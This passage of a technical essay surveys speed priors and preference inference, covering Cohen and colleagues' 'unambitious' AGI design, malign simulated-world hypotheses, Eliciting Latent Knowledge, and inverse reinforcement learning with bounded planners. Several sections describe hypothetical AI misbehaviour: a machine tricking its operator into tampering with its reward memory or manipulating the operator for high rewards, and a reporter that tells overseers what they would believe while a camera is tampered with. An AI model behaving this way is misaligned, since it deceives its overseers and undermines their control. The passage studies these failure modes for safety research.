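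However, this must also be true in the model the machine learns. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) compares two models it might learn. In the first, the reward is the number the operator types. In the second, the reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit every observation, so the machine's preference between them depends on the prior, as with the accounts of Ann. A machine using the second model would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging the tampering.

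The first version of the design penalized running time by multiplying a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each step the model could take per episode. The penalty was therefore proportional to time, as it is under KT. The model's program was drawn from the universal prior, with no penalty for the time needed to print it.

Christiano won $90 for showing what this omission allowed. If β is 0.999 and an honest model takes 10^15 steps per episode, its penalty is about 1.4 × 10^12 bits. A slightly longer program could run the same physics in advance for every possible sequence of events in the first N episodes, then print a machine that looks up the answers. This avoids almost the whole penalty and adds only the few bits needed to specify N. The penalty would work as intended only once N exceeded every number that a program of about 10^12 bits can print, and no machine will ever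 run for that many episodes. Cohen accepted the point and revised the prior. A running-time penalty has to cover all the computation behind a hypothesis, including the computation that writes its program.

The published version penalizes memory, not running time. Each model is a Turing machine with two working memories, an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes and one with ℓ cells that it uses during an episode. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, multiplied by a factor for the machine. With β = 1/2, each extra cell halves the weight. Cohen and colleagues repeat in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that their result requires a prior that limits memory rather than time.

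They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions bring about. The theorem states that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the favoured model is benign) = 1.

The argument has four steps:

1. With enough data, the favoured model's predictions about what the machine will observe stay within any chosen error ε of the truth.
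2. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the favoured model eventually stops using more memory within an episode than a perfectly accurate model needs.
3. By assumption, if ε is small enough, any model that is accurate to within ε but not benign does use more memory than that.
4. The favoured model must therefore be benign from some episode onwards.

For the second step, Cohen and colleagues treat all the models that need a lot of memory as one rival to the true model. If the true model starts with a lead of c to 1 over this rival, the probability that the rival keeps regaining first place forever is at most 1/c. A smaller β increases the lead. If the true model's machine has a share of 2^(−100) before the memory penalty, the lead is about 2^(−100)/β, so a lead of 1,000 to 1 requires a β of about 2^(−110). Each extra memory cell then puts a model 110 bits further behind, so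 a model that needs one more kilobyte than another starts about 900,000 bits behind it. How small β has to be depends on the true model's share, which nobody knows.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. They argue that tracking the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone. The error has to be small because a less accurate model could use fewer memory cells for the room and use the freed cells for the outside world. As evidence, they looked at programs on a public leaderboard for learning simple games and control tasks. Among programs with above-median scores, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the assumption but is very weak support for it, since none of those programs had to model an outside world.

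The theorem also leaves simulated worlds in the prior. The intended model itself simulates the whole world between episodes, when memory and time are not penalised. The penalty only disfavours models that simulate changes in the outside world during an episode. Inhabitants of another simulated world could also do all their thinking between episodes and leave behind a compact predictor for use in the room. The theorem addresses them only in the long run, because a predictor that eventually makes deliberately false predictions will lose weight when it does.

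Christiano noted that the theorem allows aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times, and once might be enough. Dai asked whether any β makes the machine both safe and useful. (They were discussing the version that penalised running time, but the difficulty is similar for memory.) If β is tiny, the favoured model just copies random bits and the machine learns nothing useful for a very long time. As β rises, the machine becomes more capable, and at some point it may become dangerous. Cohen proposed starting with a small β and increasing it towards that point. Dai replied that one could still overshoot without knowing how wide the safe range was, and that trial and error isn't a safe way to find out.

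Even a perfect version of the theorem would be little help in inferring Ann's reward function, because nobody observes it. The machine in the room observes its rewards, so a model that predicts them wrongly loses weight. But a simulated world whose inhabitants write out a false reward function for Ann need never make a wrong prediction. The theorem also doesn't stop the machine from manipulating its operator into giving high rewards. Dai won another $40 for pointing out this danger.

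### Why cheap reasoning survives the charge

Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* lists a series of obstacles, each of which remains after the previous one is fixed. The earlier obstacles came up alongside the simulator hypothesis. The table shows whether a running-time penalty would help with each.

| Obstacle | Would a charge for running time help? |
|---|---|
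| The universal prior ignores the fact that somebody is using it to make a decision, and outsiders who take this into account save bits | Only if their world is slow and the charge is steep |
| Outsiders can guess the data so far and build many predictors that receive it, followed by a false continuation | Not if a hypothesis can estimate how common such predictors are without running them |
| Outsiders can use real planets as "zoos" instead of simulations | Not if a hypothesis can reason about zoos in the same way |
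| Giving important places more weight requires knowing which places matter | No, because that is a question about values |

Taylor doubts that a speed prior would favour a hypothesis that models only the person in the room over one that also contains a galaxy full of zoos. The zoo hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the galaxy. A program can estimate how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo through abstract reasoning, and such a program can be both short and fast.

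A reader objected that the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would write, so it is hard to see how the reasoner could outweigh a plain model of Earth. The objection has some merit, because although estimating that zoos are common may take little computation, an effective prediction has to contain the particular message the aliens choose. The reasoner can skip the simulation only if it can guess that message from what the aliens are likely to want.

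Another comment on the post divides the task into two parts, and proposes starting by shortening the true hypothesis until it is roughly level with the hostile ones. If referring to the predictor's own source code adds almost nothing to a hypothesis's length, "the place where this code is running" becomes a short address. Designers could also supply the laws of physics, so that hypotheses need not spell them out. This directly addresses the saving in length that gives outsiders their advantage, whereas a running-time penalty does so only indirectly. It would not exclude simulations, since they can also contain copies of the code.

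The second part is to act sensibly while both kinds of hypothesis remain. Whoever designs a hostile hypothesis would probably make it agree with the true one until some late date. A helper could therefore give little weight to the periods about which its hypotheses disagree, and learn only what the person is trying to achieve in the meantime. Taylor thought this a decent approach if learning such intermediate goals is enough. It would not distinguish the account of Ann as a dieter from the account of her as a biscuit lover, because the two never disagree about what she does.

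A much steeper penalty might still work. Christiano has suggested that neural networks in which every connection has its own strength are probably safe from this problem. Many networks reuse the same numbers in many places, so a short description can specify a lot of computation, and Taylor notes that a large enough network of that kind could simulate something like the Game of Life. Without reuse, each step of computation needs its own numbers, so the length of the description grows in proportion to the computation, much as the penalty does under KT. In the discussion of Cohen's design, Christiano called it an open question whether a similar penalty, based on the size of the circuit needed for a prediction, would avoid every problem of this kind. The only good arguments he saw for safety applied when the prior considers only running time and ignores simplicity, because such a prior rules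 out all reasoning. It would also rule out any account in which Ann stops to think about the biscuit.

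## What does a strong running-time penalty do to the true explanation?

A running-time penalty counts every step, so it applies to a person's thinking as well as to a simulated world. A small penalty is enough to exclude a universe like ours. At one bit for every 10^20 steps, the universe's 10^120 steps add 10^100 bits, while a second of human thought, which Carlsmith estimates at 10^15 operations, adds only a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

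Small worlds with clever inhabitants may leave no such gap. In the earlier invented example, the small world's program was 9,300 bits shorter than the written-out approximation and took 10^12 steps. To offset that difference, the penalty must be at least 9,300 bits per 10^12 steps. A second of human thought takes a thousand times as many steps, so the same rate adds 9.3 million bits. If the small world needed 10^30 steps, a much gentler penalty would exclude it and leave human thought almost untouched. But nobody knows how few steps such a world could take, so an observer who wants to be sure of excluding it will choose a steep penalty. Steep penalties also change which ordinary explanation of Ann ranks first.

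### A table of past choices

A table of what Ann has done is one very fast account of her behaviour. The table's length grows in proportion to the number of entries, but the time to look one up grows only with the logarithm of that number (Carauleanu, *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, 2021).

Suppose we describe each situation by 29 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is dark and whether Ann has company. Each table entry then takes 30 bits, 29 for the situation and one for her choice. The instructions for searching the table take 200 bits. If the N entries are sorted, the program can find one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes log₂ N comparisons of about 30 steps each. The rival account is a rule that compares Ann's options. It is 1,000 bits long and takes a million steps per choice.

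| Measure | Cost of the table | Cost of the rule | The rule is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 30N + 200 | 1,000 | 27 choices |
| Kt | 30N + 200 + log₂(30 log₂ N) | 1,019.9 | 28 choices |
| Schmidhuber's prior | 2(30N + 200) + log₂(30 log₂ N) | 2,019.9 | 27 choices |
| KT | 30N + 200 + 30 log₂ N | 1,001,000 | 33,345 choices |
| Running time alone | 30 log₂ N | 1,000,000 | Never in practice |

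An observer who records a hundred choices a day and uses KT will prefer the table for eleven months. In that time the observer learns nothing about how Ann will behave in a new situation, because the table has no entry for it. Two longer tables that predict different next choices have the same length and speed, so the prior gives them equal weight. When Ann makes the choice, the observer adds another 30 bits to the table.

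The switch might never come with a more realistic rule. Suppose the rule reproduces one second of brain activity, or 10^15 steps, for each choice. If Ann made a choice every second for 63 years, the table would have two billion entries. Even at 100,000 bits per entry, it would be 2 × 10^14 bits long, a fifth of the rule's KT complexity. Under Kt, the rule's running time adds only about 50 bits, so a couple of extra table entries would outweigh it.

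In the comments on Carauleanu's post, one reader suggested that storing the table differently would make the lookup time constant. Christiano replied that a program must at least read the question and write the answer, which here takes 30 steps. He also pointed out that a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, can't store a big table and use only part of it. A penalty on the number of gates therefore counts every entry each time, which prevents a huge table from receiving almost no penalty. In this example, though, the table would still need tens of thousands of entries before its penalty matched that of a million-gate rule.

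The problem arises because a real observer has only a partial record of Ann's behaviour and never knows her whole policy. Twenty-nine yes-or-no facts allow about 537 million situations, so a table of the whole policy would need at least 537 million bits even if it stored only the answers. The million-step rule would easily beat that table under KT.

### How shortcuts turn into habits

A fast explanation can store some answers and compute the rest. Another commenter on Carauleanu's post gave the example of chess endgames, where databases of the best moves fill petabytes but a program that works them out takes only kilobytes. The commenter expected a penalty on both length and time to favour a mixture that stores the most common endgames and works out the others.

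The same mixture would lower the KT total for Ann's choices. Suppose 1,000 familiar situations account for 99% of her choices, and KT includes the average running time per choice. Storing those situations adds about 30,000 bits but cuts the average time from a million steps to about 10,300. The total falls from 1,001,000 bits to about 41,500.

This seems reasonable for most choices, because people do usually act from habit. Keeping the rule for the other 1% still adds about 11,000 bits, made up of 1,000 for its length and 10,000 for its average running time. Listing the unusual choices takes 30 bits each, so under KT the list replaces the rule unless the observer has recorded more than 366 of them. The explanation then leaves out Ann's reasoning and lists the choices she thought hardest about as exceptions.

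A steep penalty also favours explanations that skip checks that have never mattered. A program that predicts the movements of a thousand balls in a box has to check 499,500 pairs at each moment to detect every collision. If the balls in the data have only hit their near neighbours, a program that checks 5,000 nearby pairs fits just as well and is about a hundred times faster. If restricting the checks takes 50 extra bits of program, Kt still favours the general program, because the shortcut reduces the running-time penalty by less than 7 bits. KT favours the shortcut, even though it will miss collisions once the balls start to mix.

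For Ann, the skipped check might be whether a guest has a nut allergy. If no such guest has ever visited, a fast explanation can leave out her concern for guests altogether, even though she cares far more about their safety than about any biscuit.

### The cost of reproducing thought

A fast account often leaves out the considerations that matter most to a helper. Ann may reach for something at ten in the evening that she would not want after thinking carefully. Her *considered preferences* come from deliberation, learning and reflection, which are all slow processes.

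An explanation that runs faster than the one in which she is dieting might model only her reaching for the biscuit. If it has a reward function at all, that function will probably treat the biscuit as what she wanted, because the explanation includes no resolution for her to break.

Simulating how Ann learns takes even more steps. Ten years is about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so reproducing ten years of her experience at the brain's estimated speed takes about 3 × 10^23 steps. A snapshot of her present habits avoids those steps and makes the same predictions for today. But because it leaves out her ability to learn, it will be wrong when a doctor tells her something new, and it can't explain what she was trying to achieve when she changed her habits in the past.

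Christiano's 2012 proposal relies on a modelled person reflecting for a very long time, but the record used to choose the model contains mostly quick answers. With a steep penalty on running time, the best-scoring model would probably be good at quick answers but include little of what the person would need in order to think for longer.

We can reduce this bias by penalising only steps that must happen one after another. A nerve cell can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a second of thought involves very roughly a few hundred sequential rounds of activity, although it takes 10^15 operations in total. At one bit per round, the penalty is a few hundred bits. The small world's 10^12 steps might consist of a million rounds, each updating a million cells. Its penalty would then be a million bits, far more than its lead of 9,300 bits.

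This penalty would exclude the small world and keep an account of a quick decision. But an hour of thought also takes about a million rounds, so an account of it would receive as large a penalty as the small world. The difference in penalty is largest for snap judgements and disappears for the kind of reflection that considered preferences need.

### Reporting the facts or predicting a judge

A similar choice arises when people try to find out what information a machine holds. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI contains a predictor, which forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and cover the lens with a picture of the room. The forecasts may look identical in both cases, but the predictor must represent the tampering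 somewhere to get them right. The aim is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases:

- The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor that represent the diamond and expresses their contents in human terms.
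- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

They disagree when somebody tampers with the camera well enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most. A machine trained on people's judgements about Ann could go wrong in the same way, by learning to predict those judgements instead of learning about Ann. However, nobody can inspect Ann's reward function directly, as they could inspect the vault by opening it.

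Christiano and colleagues consider penalising the reporter's complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which might make it longer than the translator. But the translator may grow more complicated as the predictor does, and they see no obvious limit to this, while the human simulator's length depends only on the human model.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* discusses penalising computation time. The human simulator has to reason through a human's whole model of the world to answer even one question, whereas the translator might just look up the answer. But a large predictor could make the translator slow too. Suppose the human simulator takes 10^9 steps and the translator has to inspect one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. With 10^10 variables, the translator takes 10^7 steps and is a hundred times faster than the human simulator. With 10^13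 variables, it takes 10^10 steps and is ten times slower.

The translator's one lasting advantage is that it can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is going on. The human simulator must start from the video, and many real problems are hard enough that more computation would keep improving its answers. Reuse can therefore save more and more time as problems get harder, but it can't shorten the program by more than the length of the human model.

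This advantage disappears if the training questions are too easy, because the human simulator can then answer them all with a fixed amount of computation. Some very hard questions don't help either. For example, if the video shows an encrypted message, both reporters may be unable to read it. The training set needs questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's results. People also have to know the answers, which limits how hard the questions can be unless people have extra evidence, such as a look inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was much more promising than their earlier ideas, but left finding a suitable dataset as an open problem.

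In online debates in 2022, sceptics objected that the penalty must be neither too weak nor too strong. If it is too strong, it favours a lookup table of the training answers. A length penalty prevents this but also penalises a complicated translator. An invented example shows how narrow the acceptable range might be.

| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table of training answers | 5,000,000 | Almost none |
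| Human simulator | 1,000,000 | 110,000,000 |
| Direct translator | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Suppose the penalty is r bits per step. The translator scores better than the human simulator only if r is above 0.01, and better than the table only if r is below 0.3. If the translator were 4.7 million bits long, it would not score better than both at any value of r. More training data would make the table longer and widen the range of r that works, but the designers would still have to find a value in that range without knowing how long the translator is.

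Another proposal also penalises the reporter for the computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas the translator needs only the predictor's conclusion about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this proposal too. A thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for waiting can therefore answer "safe" before the predictor has determined whether the diamond will be stolen.

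In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* describes several families of proposals that run into the same difficulty. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events that fit the video. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, so is this randomised version.

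These counterexamples don't show that a time penalty usually favours the human simulator, and it might still favour the translator in many real systems. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure.

### Networks with a fixed amount of computation

An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, however hard the question is. Training therefore doesn't favour a quick way of predicting Ann over a slow one if both fit into a single run. The network's size limits the total computation instead of penalising each extra step. Its number of layers also limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, so a single run may have room for Ann's habits but not for her longer deliberations.

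Researchers disagree about how much the theory of speed priors applies here. Some argue that it is irrelevant, because training adjusts the connections of one fixed circuit and doesn't search through programs of different lengths and speeds. Others reply that the theory can be restricted to programs of a fixed size. Even if it can, we can't predict from the exchange rates in Kt and KT which of those programs training will find, so we need experiments to find out.

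Neural networks often show *double descent*, in which errors on new cases fall as the network grows, rise near the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then fall again. If size is a fair stand-in for running time, choosing the fastest network that fits the data can produce unusually bad predictions. But size depends on both the number of layers and their width, and networks with quite different proportions can perform about equally well. A penalty on the number of layers might therefore do less harm than one on total computation.

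Language models can get around the limit on a single run by writing out intermediate reasoning. Each word, or part of a word, requires another run, and later runs can use what earlier ones produced. A model could therefore work through Ann's deliberation step by step instead of predicting what she usually decides.

Developers who penalise long reasoning during training reintroduce a running-time penalty. Suppose a model gains 1 point for each correct prediction about Ann and loses 0.0002 points for each word of reasoning. It loses 0.2 points for a thousand words, so that much reasoning is worthwhile only if it makes a correct prediction at least 20 percentage points more likely. If the model can predict 90% of Ann's choices from her habits, reasoning about every choice can raise its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and training will favour a model that never reasons. A model that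 could recognise the unusual cases might still reason about those, provided that training included enough of them.

A penalty on the network's own computation may also have little effect on learning that happens inside it. Carauleanu discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that the fastest way to handle a wide range of tasks may be to include a learning procedure. The fastest such procedure won't necessarily produce fast programs. It may produce simple ones, because they are easier to find. Carauleanu suggests that the penalty might still constrain both the procedure and the programs it produces if it also covers those programs' running time. If it doesn't, a designer who chose a steep penalty to exclude slow explanations of Ann could end up with a fast learning procedure that tends to produce short, slow ones.

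## What can be added to simplicity and speed to recover preferences?

Length and running time both measure what it takes to produce Ann's behaviour, and an indifferent pair never needs much more of either than the intended pair does. To recover her preferences, an observer also has to assume something about what people want or how they fail to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann think that noisy rationality assumes too much and simplicity too little, and that there are many options between them. They hope that a few modest normative assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

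Researchers have tried writing down a planner with human weaknesses, learning the planner from examples, and using evidence from outside the policy. In each case, we can identify the assumption the method relies on to recover preferences.

### Temptation as evidence

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately and still fail to identify what they value.

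The alternative is to model the person as a planner who can give in to temptation. The model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the person's impatience. With k = 1, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts as 3.23 and $110 in 31 days as 3.44, so a month ahead the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the $100 becomes available. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this change of mind, and a *naive* planner doesn't.

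These planners are from the simulated town of doughnut shops and vegetarian cafés mentioned earlier. A naive walker sets out for the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one test, the program was given three walks by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. Of fifty human judges who saw the same walks, 54% agreed. A model without temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the trip to the café as noise.

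Evans and colleagues measured success by agreement with the human judges, and they say that finding an alternative standard is a priority. Such agreement shows that the program shares the judges' assumptions, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

The program's main assumption is its short list of planners. The list doesn't include a biscuit lover whose daytime rule covers purchases, so Ann buying a tin with a time lock becomes good evidence that she is a dieter who foresees her own weakness.

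An observer who knows what kind of mistake somebody makes can learn more from the mistake than from a rational choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it is.

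### Inferring how hard someone thought

People also make mistakes because they don't have time to think. Some models of bounded planning treat the amount of thinking Ann did as another unknown to infer from her choices, rather than penalising accounts of her that are slow to compute, as a speed prior does.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with simulated players. In one game, a player wants one of three coloured gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The player explores a random number of possible positions, 38 on average with the main settings, then follows the most promising partial plan before searching again. Because its search is limited, it may use a key on the nearest door and get stuck. An observer who knows about this limit can still infer which gem the player wanted.

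The table shows how often the true goal ranked first once three-quarters of the moves were visible. The last column gives results for a version of noisy rationality that received all the observed moves in advance, which no real observer could do.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
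| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Noisy rationality did badly in the larger tasks mainly because its calculations didn't finish. Its scores of 33% and 5% are what guessing would achieve. With advance knowledge, it did better than the limited planner in all four tasks. The table is therefore better evidence that the limited planner saves computation than that it models the mind more accurately. In the gem game, the limited planner needed an average of 0.86 seconds per move, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary noisy rationality.

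A small pilot study gives more direct evidence about psychology. Eight people watched ten recorded games and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated more strongly with the limited planner's inferences (0.89) than with those from noisy rationality (0.51). When real people played, the limited planner identified their goals in 79% of gem games and 73% of word games.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation each person uses. Suppose somebody in a maze walks to an orange star when it is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when the orange one is harder to find, though no further away. Noisy rationality predicts the same behaviour both times because its predictions depend only on what each option is worth. Modelling the person as a planner with limited search explains the difference.

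Jacob and colleagues simulated maze players who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality, and recovered the five search depths almost perfectly. They suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. These errors occurred even though the observer correctly assumed the kind of planner that had generated the data.

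The advantage almost disappeared with real people. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when it grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for noisy rationality. In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for the best existing method. The inferred amounts of thinking were more informative, rising with a player's rating and with the time allowed for each move. But the chess model assumes that everyone wants to win, so it might infer that a parent who loses to a child on purpose barely thinks.

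These methods rule out the negated pair by assuming that thinking brings people's choices closer to what they want. Suppose Ann eats the biscuit 90% of the time when she decides within a second, but only 20% of the time after a ten-minute wait. Under this assumption, she wants to refuse it. On the negated account, she wants the biscuit and thinking makes her choices worse. This also fits her behaviour, but assuming that her planner searches for higher rewards excludes it. The assumption is usually sensible, although people can also talk themselves into things, and Ann might spend the ten minutes inventing excuses.

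Later models have changed some of the other assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to list every possible goal in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead lets the program propose goals as it watches and test them with a limited planner. When a player puts the letter "i" on top of "n", for example, the program may suggest "pink". *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) keeps noisy rationality and acknowledges that this accounts only for non-systematic mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026), whose work on people who are still learning was described earlier, attribute mistakes to inexperience. They assume that practice brings people closer to what they want, much as the other models assume that thinking brings them closer.

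### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

All these planners are simplified models of real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a small error in the assumed planner causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred reward. They examine two kinds of error: small changes to the observed policy and wrong values for the planner's parameters. Simple examples show that either can have a large effect on the inferred reward.

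Suppose Ann eats a biscuit 50.5% of the time. Under noisy rationality, this implies that she likes biscuits very slightly. But suppose one percentage point of that is due only to the tin being at eye level, and the observer's planner omits this effect. Without it, she would eat a biscuit 49.5% of the time, which implies a very slight dislike. The error in the inferred reward is tiny, but it reverses the sign. A helper who only has to decide whether to provide biscuits will treat a slight liking the same as a strong one, and so will provide them every time even though Ann slightly dislikes them.

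An error in Ann's assumed impatience can have an even larger effect. Suppose she is equally likely to eat the biscuit or refuse it, and her only reason to refuse is better health a year from now. Under noisy rationality, the two options must be worth the same to her. If the pleasure of the biscuit is 1 and the observer assumes that she discounts the future by 1% a day, the inferred value of her health is 1/0.99^365, or about 39. If the observer assumes 2% a day, the inferred value is about 1,594, which is 41 times as large.

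Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on players who didn't fit its assumptions. When players explored only about 8 positions on average instead of the assumed 38, the method's accuracy in the gem game fell from 73% to 53%, partly because erratic players are harder for any observer to read. When players had a better sense of distance in the maze than the method assumed, its accuracy rose to 90%. Overestimating somebody's competence may therefore be worse than underestimating it.

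*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes two ways to reduce such errors. Researchers can add more detail to the planner by hand or try to learn it from data.

### Learning the planner from examples

Listing every human weakness in advance seems hopeless. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer whose list of biases contains only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A helper acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

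A trained neural network acted as the planner. It took a map and a reward function as input and produced a policy. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some people were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version, which made twelve types in all.

Because a planner and a reward function can compensate for each other's errors, the network needed a further assumption. One method gave the network 7,000 examples in which the reward was known, then had it infer the reward in 1,000 others. Another used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate a rational planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

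The table shows results for people who give in to temptation without foreseeing it. The middle column shows how much of the maximum reward a helper would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function. The last column shows how many of the person's moves the planner and reward function predicted after the walls had moved.

| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational planner | 86.4% | 60.1% |
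| Assume noisy rationality | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Start near rationality, then learn both | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The most helpful method was the worst at predicting moves. The best predictor, which learned both parts from scratch, was almost useless for helping. Its training required only that the two parts produce the right moves together, so nothing made the reward function meaningful by itself. The pattern is not limited to temptation, because this method earned 2.6% for all twelve types of person.

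Better prediction of real people would not solve the problem. Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. Suppose a future version predicted every choice Ann would make. The observer would then know her whole policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem already assumes that the observer knows it.

Averaged over all twelve types, learning from known rewards earned 89.5%, starting near rationality earned 86.4%, and assuming noisy rationality earned 79.7%. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its results. For rational people, the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%, while an exact planner earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. However, the exact planner earned only 8.7%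 for people who were overconfident and noisy, so precise planning helps little when the model of the person is wrong.

### What known rewards do for simplicity

Known rewards also let a simplicity prior favour a planner that responds to rewards, which it couldn't do before. A planner that ignores rewards would have to store a separate policy for each of the 7,000 examples, whereas one that uses them can compute all 7,000 policies with the same short program. The negated planner fails completely because, given the known rewards, it predicts the opposite of what the person did.

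The bad accounts are now possible only as exceptions to a normal planner. For example, Ann's planner might work normally everywhere except with biscuits, where it does the reverse of what she wants. If stating this exception takes 10 bits, the prior odds against it are about a thousand to one. That is a much larger margin than in the earlier table, where the intended pair's two-bit lead over its negation gave odds of only four to one.

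This approach requires somebody to supply the known rewards. We might give Ann a game, tell her to win, and assume that she wants to, but her evening weakness for biscuits may not appear in the game. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, though they admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2025) also learns from examples of behaviour labelled with rewards, and such labels carry the normative assumptions of whoever wrote them.

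Starting near rationality requires no labels, but it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This assumption excludes the negated pair, but the greedy pair, in which Ann is perfectly rational, fits it better than any accurate account of her weaknesses. The method works only if limits on the reward function, or the variety of tasks, stop it from treating every mistake as a preference.

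### Reading the algorithm in the head

Reading the algorithm in the head of Alice, the poker player, could show whether she called to win the money or to flatter Bob, but only if we knew what its variables meant. Philosophers and computer scientists call the question of what such variables mean the *symbol grounding* problem.

Suppose a brain scan finds a quantity x that Alice calculates from her cards, and shows that she calls whenever x is above one half. If x is her estimate of the chance of winning, she wants to win. If x is her estimate of the chance of losing, she wants to lose and has misread her cards. The numbers and calculations are the same either way. The two interpretations are again a negated pair, because the second reverses both the goal and the meaning of x.

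An observer could follow Alice through a hundred hands. If x is usually high in hands that she would win, most of her beliefs are true rather than false when x is read as her chance of winning instead of losing. That reading is much more natural, but choosing it requires assuming that people's beliefs are mostly accurate. This assumption serves the same purpose as "thinking helps" did for limited planners. It would be least reliable for somebody with a persistent false belief, such as a gambler who always thinks a win is due.

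It also assumes that we can find x, although a brain may spread an estimate over many cells and mix it with other things. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in practice we could learn what a human Alice wanted by watching her play other hands, such as one in which she already knew Bob's cards. But they add that we make a huge number of normative assumptions whenever we interpret people this way. For instance, we assume that Alice wants the same thing in both hands.

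### Scoring what the behaviour achieves

An observer can also ask which goals Ann's behaviour serves unusually well. This differs from asking how hard the behaviour is to produce, so the argument against measures of that difficulty doesn't apply.

The blog post *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* defines an agent's intelligence relative to a given goal. The agent's score is how well the goal would be met if the agent ran its program, averaged over possible universes with more weight on simple ones. To infer Ann's goal, we might look for one that gives her a high score, but we need to compare that score with chance, because a goal that counts every outcome as perfect gives everyone the highest score.

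The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that makes this comparison and also penalises complicated goals. In a simplified form, the score of a goal R is

score(R) = −log₂(share of random policies that serve R at least as well as Ann's does) − K(R).

If only one random policy in a thousand serves the goal as well as Ann's does, the goal's score is about 10 bits minus the length of its description in bits. The planner's length doesn't affect the score.

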